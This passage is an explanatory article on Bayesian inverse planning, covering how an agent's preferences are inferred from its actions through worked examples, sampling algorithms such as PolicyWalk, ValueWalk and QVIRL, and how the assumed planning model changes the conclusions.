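# Bayesian inverse planning: inferring preferences from behaviour, and how the result depends on the assumed model of planning

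## What does it mean to infer preferences by inverting a model of planning?

Bayesian inverse planning infers an agent's preferences from its actions. The observer assumes a planning model, which describes how preferences lead to actions. The observer then inverts the model, using Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities given evidence) to reason from actions back to preferences. Cognitive scientists use the method to explain how people understand one another. In machine learning, it is the probabilistic form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function (a numerical description of preferences) from behaviour.

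A woman leaves her office at lunchtime and comes to a crossroads. A bakery that sells coffee is one minute to the east, but she walks three minutes north to a café, finds that it has closed permanently, and turns back. She seems to have wanted the café's coffee, but that inference assumes she didn't know it had closed. If she did know, wanting that coffee doesn't explain the same steps, and an observer has to look for another preference, perhaps for the walk itself.

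### The parts of the problem

The usual mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. Each of its *states* specifies whatever matters for what happens next. Here, that is where the woman is and whether the café is open. Her *actions* are the options available in a state, such as turning north or east. *Transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. A step north almost certainly takes her nearer the café, while joining the bakery's queue might have a 0.8 probability of getting her a coffee before her break ends.

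A *reward function* gives a number to each state, action or transition. These numbers represent how much she cares, not payments she receives. Suppose café coffee is worth 10 to her, bakery coffee 6 (ignoring the queue), and each minute of walking −1. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, the café's reward of 10 is worth 7.29 at the crossroads, three minutes away.

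The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Walking north subtracts 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and the coffee at the end adds 7.29, so the Q-value of going north is 4.58. Going east subtracts 1 and adds 5.4, for a Q-value of 4.40, so north is slightly better. With γ = 0.8, the values become 2.68 for north and 3.80 for east, and she should go to the bakery, although she likes both coffees as much as before. These values assume that the café is open. If it has shut, she never receives the 10, and the walk north is worth −2.71, not counting the walk back.

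A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "At the crossroads, go north nine times in ten" is one line of a policy. The planning model connects a reward function to a policy. In a very simple planning model, she takes the action with the higher Q-value nine times in ten.

### Running the model backwards

The observer can see the walk but not the 10 and the 6. Suppose he considers just two reward functions, one on which she prefers the café enough to walk there and one on which she prefers the bakery. His *prior* is the probability he gives each before she moves. Most people from that office go to the bakery, so he starts at 0.3 for the café and 0.7 for the bakery. The *likelihood* is the probability of what she did, given a reward function and the planning model. If she believes the café is open, the model gives a probability of 0.9 that she goes north if she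 prefers the café and 0.1 if she prefers the bakery. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.27 for the café and 0.07 for the bakery. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the *posterior*, which is a probability of about 0.79 that she prefers the café.

If the observer instead assumes that she knew about the closure, east is the better action under either reward function. North then has a likelihood of 0.1 under both, so the posterior stays at the prior of 0.3. Changing one assumption about her beliefs has moved the posterior from 0.79 to 0.30.

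The whole framework fits in one line:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, planning model) × P(reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer computes the product on the right for every candidate reward function and rescales.

Most of the assumptions are in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the states, actions and transitions as known. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward and isn't, for instance, trying things out to see what happens. They also assume a stationary policy, one that doesn't change with time or with what the agent has done or seen before. Stationarity lets them multiply the probabilities of single actions to get the probability of a whole sequence. Finally, they assume that an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value. This makes the agent Boltzmann-rational,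 meaning that it is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

The prior limits which preferences the observer can infer, because a reward function that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the agent does. The calculation above could not have shown that the woman likes the walk, because neither candidate reward function allowed for it. People seem to base their priors partly on their own preferences. In the experiment behind *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (2024), people watched "dictators", players who decide how to split money with someone else, and estimated each one's social preference. Their first guess, before any observation, correlated with their own preference at 0.38. A prior's influence should shrink as evidence comes in, and the results over the whole task roughly fit this. The correlation between observers'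 own preferences and their average estimates was 0.56 when they got no information and 0.31 when they saw the dictator's choices.

### Where the framework came from

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference, and econometricians have built on it with statistical models of how people choose cars, telephone services and refrigerators. Those models mostly deal with a single choice from a fixed set of options. Someone walking through town makes a sequence of choices, each partly for what it makes possible later, so inferring their preferences from the route requires a theory of how they plan.

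Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that maximises reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the opposite problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them.

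Ramachandran and Amir objected to searching for a single reward function because a typical problem contains too little information to determine one. In their small example, an agent keeps returning to a state that leads at random to any of three places, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour. They therefore computed a probability distribution over reward functions. Their method also doesn't require a complete description of the agent's policy or an agent that never errs. Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of this method. When the policy is fully known and optimal, their algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

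Psychologists arrived at the same formula from a different question, how people infer each other's mental states. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett had argued that we explain behaviour by expecting others to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT turned that expectation into a computational model, first in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* and then, under the method's current name, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the fullest statement and compares the task to vision. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. In the same way, an observer has to recover the plan from the actions. Their version infers goals, which are a simple kind of reward function in which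 the agent receives a negative reward for each step until it reaches the goal.

### Do people infer preferences this way?

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) provide the most direct test of preference inference in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. In their opening example, Alice picks a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. She probably likes eggplant if no other box has it, but if hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

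In one experiment, 85 undergraduates each ranked 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made. For about half the participants, the options were bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained a candy X. They ranked the cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the chooser had a preference for X. Someone who takes a single piece of X and gives up one piece each of four other candies must like X a good deal. Someone who takes X with three other candies, when the alternative is one piece of something else, may just want more candy. The other participants ranked choices among sets of electric shocks by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

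In the model, an option's value is the sum of its items' values, and people are exponentially more likely to choose better options. Inverting the model gives an estimate of a person's preferences from their choice. Jern and colleagues fitted none of its parameters to the rankings. The model's ranking of the candy cards had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the participants' average ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the model ranked cards by the expected value of X, and 0.93 when it ranked them by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite.

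How strongly the correlation of 0.98 supports the inverse model depends on whether other models could also produce it. Ranking the candy cards by likelihood alone, without considering how probable the choice was under other preferences, gave a correlation of −0.51. That version goes wrong on cards with only one bag, where the chooser takes X whatever her preferences, and people don't make this mistake. A model with ten surface features, such as the number of candies given up, reached 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks on choices held back from its training. The shock results are weaker at the level of individuals: for 21 of 39 participants, a single feature did as well as the inverse model, so many of them may have been using a shortcut.

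The model's choice rule mattered surprisingly little. With a normal distribution for the hidden influences on choice, the correlations were 0.97 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. With choice probabilities proportional to value, they were 0.96 and 0.71. The candy rankings are therefore good evidence that people invert some rule for how choices come about, but they barely help identify which rule.

A further experiment does rule out one candidate, the model in which people always choose the best option. Under that model, watching someone make the same choice again teaches the observer nothing. Thirty online participants compared eight pairs of choices that would give equally strong evidence if the chooser were a perfect maximiser. Some pairs differed only in repetition. In all eight, participants judged one side to be stronger evidence, as the model with occasional mistakes predicted. People apparently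 expect others to choose well but sometimes make mistakes.

Baker and colleagues used mazes to study how people infer the goals of an agent that plans over time. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals, around a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. They compared these ratings with the predictions of four models over 99 stimuli. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the dot's whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point.

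| Model of the agent | Correlation, judging as the dot moves | Correlation, judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal, with possible subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Heuristic: the goal it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The heuristic does nearly as well as the best planning model. The two make the same prediction on most trials, so the case for inverse planning rests on the trials where they differ. In some of these, the wall had a gap but the dot went around the wall. A dot heading for goal B would have had a shorter path through the gap, so the detour is evidence against B, even at a later moment when the dot's latest steps fit A and B equally well. At that moment, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them equally likely. To make this inference, an observer has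 to consider what the dot would have done if its goal had been B, which requires a model of planning.

In those mazes the agent sees everything, so the models could not handle the closed café. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied nearly the same case. A hungry student leaves his office and can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building to a second parking spot that he couldn't see before, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably believed the Mexican truck was in the second spot, although it was not on campus that day. Their model reproduces this judgement by inferring beliefs and desires together. Its likelihood has separate factors for what the agent sees, how he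 revises his beliefs and how he uses them to plan. A version that gives the student only true beliefs cannot represent him walking towards a truck that isn't there.

Children make simpler inferences of the same sort. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, modelled an earlier experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. The children then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked, twice, with different toys the second time. The puppet did the same thing in every condition, but the children picked the disc more often when he had passed over a larger share of other toys: on average 0.96 times out of two when the box held only discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were discs, and 1.67 times when 18 per cent were.

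Later researchers have mostly built on these results. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the inference to a single still picture, where the observer has to guess both where the agent came from and where it is going. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) uses preference inference with a Boltzmann-rational policy as part of a theory of how people decide whom to learn from.

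These experiments measure how closely a model's inferences match those of human observers. The candy choosers were hypothetical and the aliens were dots, so there were no true preferences against which to check either set of inferences. People may well infer each other's preferences by inverting a planning model, but those inferences can be wrong if the planning model is wrong.

### Why infer the reward and not just copy the behaviour?

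Predicting what the woman would do after something changes takes more than a record of her policy. If the café to the north has closed, a perfect copy of her habits from last month still leads there. Someone who knows that she values good coffee at 10 and a minute's walk at −1 can work out where she would go now, even if she has never been there. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the reward to the policy mainly because the reward is a short description of the task that carries over to new conditions, so a new policy can be derived from it whenever the environment changes.

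An inferred reward function can also be used to find better behaviour than the person's own. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) inferred the preferences of agents that acted suboptimally, then computed policies for those preferences. These policies satisfied the agents' preferences better than their own behaviour did, whereas copying that behaviour would have reproduced its mistakes. This improvement depends on using the planning model to separate mistakes from preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assumed an agent that acts nearly optimally for what it wants.

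The two aims make very different demands. For imitation, the inferred reward is only a means of reproducing the behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A wrong planning model does limited harm here because an error in the inferred beliefs can offset an error in the inferred preferences. Someone who wants the walk and knows the café is shut makes the same trip north as someone who wants the coffee and thinks it is open, so an imitator that infers the wrong combination still goes north.

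For someone who wants to help her, the two pairs call for opposite actions. Telling her about the closure saves her a wasted trip if one pair is right and is useless if the other is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that inferred preferences can differ from the demonstrator's real ones when the goal is imitation, but that their accuracy is essential when the goal is to understand a person's motives. The standard planning models do not describe people very accurately. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, list false beliefs, poor planning and choices that are inconsistent over time among the ways in which people depart from them. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever specify a planning model without such errors, except possibly for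 very narrow domains.

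## How is the posterior over rewards computed?

In the café calculation, the woman took the better action nine times in ten, however much better it was. Most researchers use a planning model in which the size of the difference matters. The observer then has to work out what each action would be worth to her under each candidate reward function, which means solving her planning problem again for every candidate. This step takes most of the computing time.

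### The calculation, step by step

With a short list of candidate reward functions, the observer can do the whole calculation exactly:

1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, solve the planning problem to get the Q-value of every action in every state.
3. Use the planning model to turn the Q-values into action probabilities.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent took. The product is the candidate's likelihood.
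5. Multiply each likelihood by the prior, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one.

The prior in step 1 depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a prior peaked at zero if most states probably don't matter to the agent, and a prior with peaks at both extremes if the agent is trying to reach a goal.

The usual method for step 2 is value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action gives, until the values converge.

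Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, apply the procedure to a cartoon in which a robot and a cube of cheese move around a kitchen. Each may want to reach a particular tile, and the robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. That makes 30 combinations of motives. The researchers run value iteration for each combination and update all 30 probabilities after every move. In one animation the robot is helpful, but the posterior does not settle on that motive. The cheese has already reached its tile, so a helpful robot and an indifferent one would both leave it alone.

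Step 3 normally uses the Boltzmann formula:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The left side is the probability of action a in state s, Q\* is the Q-value, and the sum on the right runs over every action a′ available in s. β sets how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always picking the best one.

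With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the actions' Q-values. At β = 2, a gap of 0.1 gives the better action a probability of 0.55, and a gap of 1 gives it 0.88, so small mistakes are more common than large ones. For the woman at the crossroads, north was worth 4.58 and east 4.40, so at β = 2 she would go north only 59 per cent of the time. For her to go north 90 per cent of the time, β would have to be about 12. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

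### Two shops

Suppose shop A is one step from a woman's door and shop B is three steps away in the other direction. Her trip ends when she reaches either shop, and for now she can't turn back once she has set off. Under one hypothesis, her reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and under the other it is the reverse. She receives the reward on the step that takes her into the shop. The discount factor is 0.9, with the first step undiscounted, and β is 2. A visit to A is worth 1 if she prefers A, and a visit to B is worth 0.9², or 0.81, if she prefers B.

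Her first step is towards B.

| | If she prefers A | If she prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of stepping towards A | 1 | 0 |
| Q-value of stepping towards B | 0 | 0.81 |
| Probability of stepping towards B | 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119 | e^1.62 / (1 + e^1.62) = 0.835 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.060 | 0.5 × 0.835 = 0.417 |
| Posterior | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The posterior of 0.875 for "prefers B" depends heavily on β. The same step gives 0.72 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. At β = 0 the posterior stays at 0.5, because a random walker's steps carry no information about what she wants.

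The posterior also depends on the rule against turning back. If she prefers A and can turn round, she loses little by first stepping towards B, because she can retrace it and still reach A on her third step, for a value of 0.81 instead of 1. The probability of that first step under "prefers A" therefore rises from 0.119 to 0.406, and the posterior for "prefers B" falls to 0.673.

When she can turn back, her later steps are evidence too. A second step towards B has a probability of 0.415 if she prefers A and 0.585 if she prefers B. Multiplying these in raises the posterior probability that she prefers B to 0.743, and the third step, into the shop, raises it to 0.912. The 0.585 is low for someone already a third of the way to the shop she wants because the model treats each step as a fresh choice that she may get wrong. Doubling back delays her by only two steps, so she often does so in this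 model.

The same property affects larger problems. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested a Boltzmann observer on an agent collecting keys in a maze. The agent turned back for a key it needed to reach a blue gem, but the observer kept assigning a high probability to a yellow gem.

### Why listing every candidate stops working

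Comparing two hypotheses required solving two planning problems, one for each. If the reward in each state can take any of ten values, a grid of nine squares has a billion candidate reward functions, and a grid of 144 squares has 10^144.

Even a single planning problem can be too large. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered at most 20 possible goals, but their domains had up to about 10^30 states, since each state records every key, door or block. In many of these domains, standard value iteration had not converged after a million iterations. Inference can therefore take too long because there are too many reward functions, because each is too hard to plan for, or both.

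### PolicyWalk: sampling reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir handled the large number of reward functions by sampling them. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a probability distribution by a random walk. The walk starts at some reward function, and each step proposes a small random change to the current one. If the new version has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If it is only a third as probable, the walk moves there one time in three and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the list of reward functions visited approximates the posterior. Each move depends only on the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the observer never has to compute the total in step 5.

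Each proposed change to the reward function would normally require solving the planning problem again. PolicyWalk saves work by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward function. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the algorithm can quickly check whether the old policy is still optimal after the change. If another action now has a higher Q-value, the algorithm replans starting from the old policy, which usually takes only a few steps.

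Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of sampling steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They regard this as harmless because scaling all rewards back up doesn't change the optimal policy. But with β fixed, smaller rewards narrow the gaps between Q-values, which makes the agent's choices closer to random. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a competent agent in a large environment, whose choices would give the posterior sharp peaks that a random walk has trouble moving between.

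Their likelihood also has a problem, because their formula for the posterior absorbs the sum in the Boltzmann formula into a single constant, although that sum differs between reward functions. As a result, adding the same bonus to every state raises a reward function's score even though it doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this choice of likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Later methods keep the sum.

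In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's estimates came much closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success when they tried PolicyWalk. Their results depended mostly on the starting point, and the walk made only a small but consistent improvement on the initial reward function, so it probably did not explore the posterior.

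### ValueWalk: sampling values instead

Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but the opposite direction takes one line of arithmetic:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

In the two-shop example with turning back allowed, a woman who prefers B has a Q-value of 0.81 for her first step towards it. Her best next action has a Q-value of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the first step is therefore 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which is correct because she gets no reward until she arrives.

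*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this asymmetry in an algorithm called ValueWalk. The algorithm proposes a set of Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, uses the formula above to find the rewards they imply, and computes the prior from those rewards. It never has to solve a planning problem. The calculation is also differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version of MCMC that uses the distribution's gradient to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted.

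Bajgar and colleagues compared the algorithms on small grids, measuring the time each took to produce an effective sample, one as informative as an independent draw. They also ran PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian method to separate the effects of the two improvements.

| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
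| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Better sampling makes it about 13 times as fast, and working with values makes it a further 24 times as fast. On the nine-state grid, where the results were also compared, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors.

ValueWalk also works when states are continuous, as in a simulated moon landing, but it is slow there. Training took 2 to 19 hours on three standard control tasks, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, a method that Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to reach near-expert performance.

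AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference, which assumes a shape for the posterior, such as a bell curve, and adjusts it until it fits. But AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, which makes its posterior over rewards far too narrow. QVIRL, the successor to ValueWalk, instead fits a bell-shaped distribution over the Q-values, including how they vary together, and derives the distribution over rewards from it (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

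A 90 per cent interval for a reward should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. In tests on 100 random grids of 64 squares, ValueWalk's intervals contained it 88.8 per cent of the time and QVIRL's 90.1 per cent, but AVRIL's only 52.1 per cent. QVIRL can also learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. With 20 demonstrations, it averaged 19.7 points at Pong, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a leading method that returns a single estimate.

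The demonstrators in the grid test were simulated agents that followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, so the good coverage shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well when the planning model is right. The intervals measure uncertainty about the rewards given the planning model and don't include uncertainty about the model itself.

### Inferring β, beliefs and transitions as well

An observer who doesn't know β can give it a prior and infer it together with the reward. Each hypothesis is then a pair, such as "prefers B, and β is 2", and Bayes' rule applies to the pairs as it did to single reward functions. The probability that she prefers B is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs in which she does.

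Suppose that in the original version of the two-shop problem, without turning back, β is equally likely to be 0 or 2. One step towards B gives a posterior of 0.68 for "prefers B", down from 0.875, because she may be walking at random. The step barely changes the probability that β is 2, which goes from 0.5 to 0.49. If she makes ten separate trips and nine start towards B, that probability rises to 0.94, since a random walker would rarely be so consistent.

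Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's algorithm draws a reward function from its prior and β from a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. It then computes the resulting policy and accepts or rejects the pair according to how well that policy explains the actions.

Beliefs can be inferred in the same way. Evans and colleagues jointly infer a person's preferences, beliefs, degree of randomness and way of discounting the future. In one of their examples, someone takes a long route through a neighbourhood where a noodle shop has closed. If she was fairly sure that it was open, the route makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot. If she didn't think it was open, the route is equally probable however much she likes them. The joint posterior preserves this connection between her beliefs and her preferences. An observer who looked only at the average estimate of how much she likes noodles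 would not know that asking what she believed could resolve the ambiguity.

Bajgar and colleagues show that ValueWalk can also infer unknown transition probabilities, by sampling them along with the Q-values and adding the observed outcomes to the likelihood. This is different from inferring the agent's beliefs, because the algorithm uses the same transition probabilities for the world and for what the agent expects. It can therefore represent an observer's uncertainty about how a town is laid out, but not the mistaken beliefs of a woman who is wrong about the layout.

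Joint inference makes the calculation larger. Evans and colleagues replace each continuous quantity with a grid of values and enumerate the combinations. This is practical only because their scenes have few restaurants and few unknowns.

### Writing the planner as a program

Probabilistic programming avoids much of the work of deriving a new likelihood and writing new inference code each time the planning model changes. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also makes random choices, so each run produces one sample from the prior. For the two shops, the program would toss a coin to decide which shop the woman prefers, compute her Q-values, and sample her first step using the Boltzmann formula.

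The simplest way to invert the program is to run it many times and keep only the runs that match what she did. Out of 10,000 runs, about 4,770 would start with a step towards B, and she would prefer B in about 4,174 of those. The ratio is 0.875, the same as before, and this method doesn't require applying Bayes' rule by hand.

Evans and colleagues wrote their planner in a language called WebPPL, as two short functions that call each other. One chooses an action according to its expected utility, and the other computes that utility by simulating the next state and calling the first function to predict what the agent would do there. WebPPL's built-in inference then computes the posterior over rewards from the observed actions. To give the agent a bias, the programmer changes a line or two of the planner without changing the inference.

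Automatic inversion is computationally demanding. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018) explains that the inference algorithm has to behave reasonably for any program a user might write. Keeping only the runs that match the observed actions is impractical for long sequences, because almost no run will match. The choice of sampler matters a lot in the snapshot problem that Chandra and colleagues studied, where the observer sees only a still picture. An earlier method simulated whole paths and discarded those that missed the observed position, using over 300,000 paths per goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues got comparable results with ten paths by building them outwards from the observed position.

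Planners written in other languages are harder to invert, because the observer can run them but can't directly compute the probability of a given action. The algorithms in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) treat these planners as black boxes. They either estimate the missing probabilities or sample in a way that makes the probabilities cancel out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled the agent as a program that plans as it goes. The agent searches for a while, follows the resulting partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out. The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit and extends only the plans that have run out, so it never needs a complete policy for every goal.

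In the maze with keys and gems, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, against 154 seconds for a Boltzmann observer using value iteration. Three quarters of the way through the agent's path, SIPS ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of problems. The Boltzmann observer did so in 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among three gems. Value iteration had not converged, so the comparison mainly shows how much computation planning takes. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the Boltzmann observer the states the agent would visit, so that it could concentrate its planning there, it ranked the right gem first in 80 per cent of problems.

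The tools have become easier to use since then. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used a language model to translate a written description of an obstacle course and a player's moves into code, then ran inverse planning on that code. NIPE's judgements about the player's goal were closer to people's than those of language models answering directly. As of 2026, several laboratories use memo, a programming language built for models of this kind. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, describe how programmers combine commands such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses" into a model that runs quickly on graphics processors.

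### A full posterior or a single best estimate?

Inverse reinforcement learning has been used at scale for navigation in Google Maps and for driving in heavy traffic. As Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues note, this work generally returns one reward function, not a distribution. One common choice is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable reward function. Another is the posterior mean, the average of the reward functions weighted by their probabilities. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), several well-known methods that aren't presented as Bayesian can be read as MAP estimates.

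The MAP estimate can mislead when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to add chilli to someone's lunch. The most probable reward function, with probability 0.4, makes chilli worth 1. Three others, with probability 0.2 each, make chilli worth −1 but differ on everything else. An assistant using the MAP estimate would add the chilli, but its mean value under the posterior is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so leaving it out is better.

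An observer who must act now, in the same environment, and cares only about the average result needs just the posterior mean of the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss over the whole posterior is the best policy for that mean reward function.

But the mean leaves out the observer's uncertainty. In one of the ValueWalk experiments, an agent on a nine-square grid always heads for a corner where its run ends. The corner may be rewarding, or every other square may be unpleasant and the corner a way out. The posterior includes both explanations, and it shows that the corner's reward can be negative only if the rewards elsewhere are negative too. The two explanations predict different behaviour if someone improves the other squares. A single reward function can represent only one of them or an average of the two.

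Keeping the whole distribution should also help an observer avoid bad outcomes and decide what to ask. On the first, QVIRL's results are unimpressive. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues computed cautious policies that maximise the average return in the worst tenth of cases. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward, this raised QVIRL's worst-case return only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while its average return over the posterior fell from 106.4 to 89.6. (Averages can exceed 100 because they cover all the reward functions in the posterior.)

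In the moon-landing task, the observer could choose the situations from which the expert would demonstrate next. Choosing those where QVIRL's posterior was most uncertain, or where a mistake could have the worst consequences, led to substantially better landings than choosing at random.

The main reason for settling on one estimate is that sampling the full posterior takes more computation. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) tried sampling the full posterior over what a person wants, given the state in which they left a room. The sampler's developers did not pursue it further because it was slower and noisier than a method that climbs directly to one best estimate, and they averaged the samples into a single estimate anyway.

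## How does the assumed planning model change what the same behaviour reveals?

An agent chooses between A and B three times, and picks A, then A again, then B. An observer considers two reward functions. On one, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and on the other the values are swapped. He gives each a prior probability of 0.5. What he concludes depends on how he thinks the agent turns preferences into choices:

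| Planning model | Likelihood of A, A, B if the agent prefers A | Likelihood if it prefers B | Posterior for "prefers A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 0.0925 | 0.0125 | 0.881 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.089 | 0.622 |
| Picks A 70 per cent of the time from habit | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

With a Boltzmann-rational agent, the choice of B cancels one of the choices of A, leaving odds of e^β to 1 that the agent prefers A. The more reliable the agent, the stronger the evidence from the remaining choice of A. An agent that acts from habit would choose the same way whatever it wanted, so its choices carry no information about its preferences. More data of the same kind widens the gap between the two models' conclusions. After 300 choices in the same proportions, the posterior probability that the agent prefers A would be almost exactly 1 under the Boltzmann model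 with β = 0.5, and still 0.5 under the habit model.

### Perfect choice and random slips

Under exact optimality, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value, so the observer has to explain every action by a preference and none by a mistake. The sequence A, A, B is impossible under both of his reward functions, so his posterior is undefined. To explain the sequence, he would have to add a reward function under which A and B have equal value.

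The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random slips, independent from one step to the next. The agent ignores its future slips when it plans, calculating Q-values as if it will make the best choice at every later step.

Maximum causal entropy, a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2010, builds the randomness into the plan. It is a common choice in machine learning, and Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to study medical decisions. The model has three equations:

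P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The first is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, and the second is the usual definition of a Q-value. The third changes the value of a state, which is normally the Q-value of its best action, to a "soft" maximum that also grows with the number of good actions. A state with one action worth 1 has a value of 1, and a state with three such actions has a value of 1 + log 3, or about 2.10.

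Suppose a corridor leads left to a single door and right to a room with three doors, and every door is worth 1. With no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational agent goes each way half the time, while a maximum causal entropy agent goes right 75 per cent of the time. Now suppose an observer who doesn't know what the doors are worth sees someone go each way equally often. If the observer assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1, he infers that the left door is worth the same as each of the others, but if he assumes maximum causal entropy, he infers that it is worth 1.10 more.

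### Options that are nearly the same

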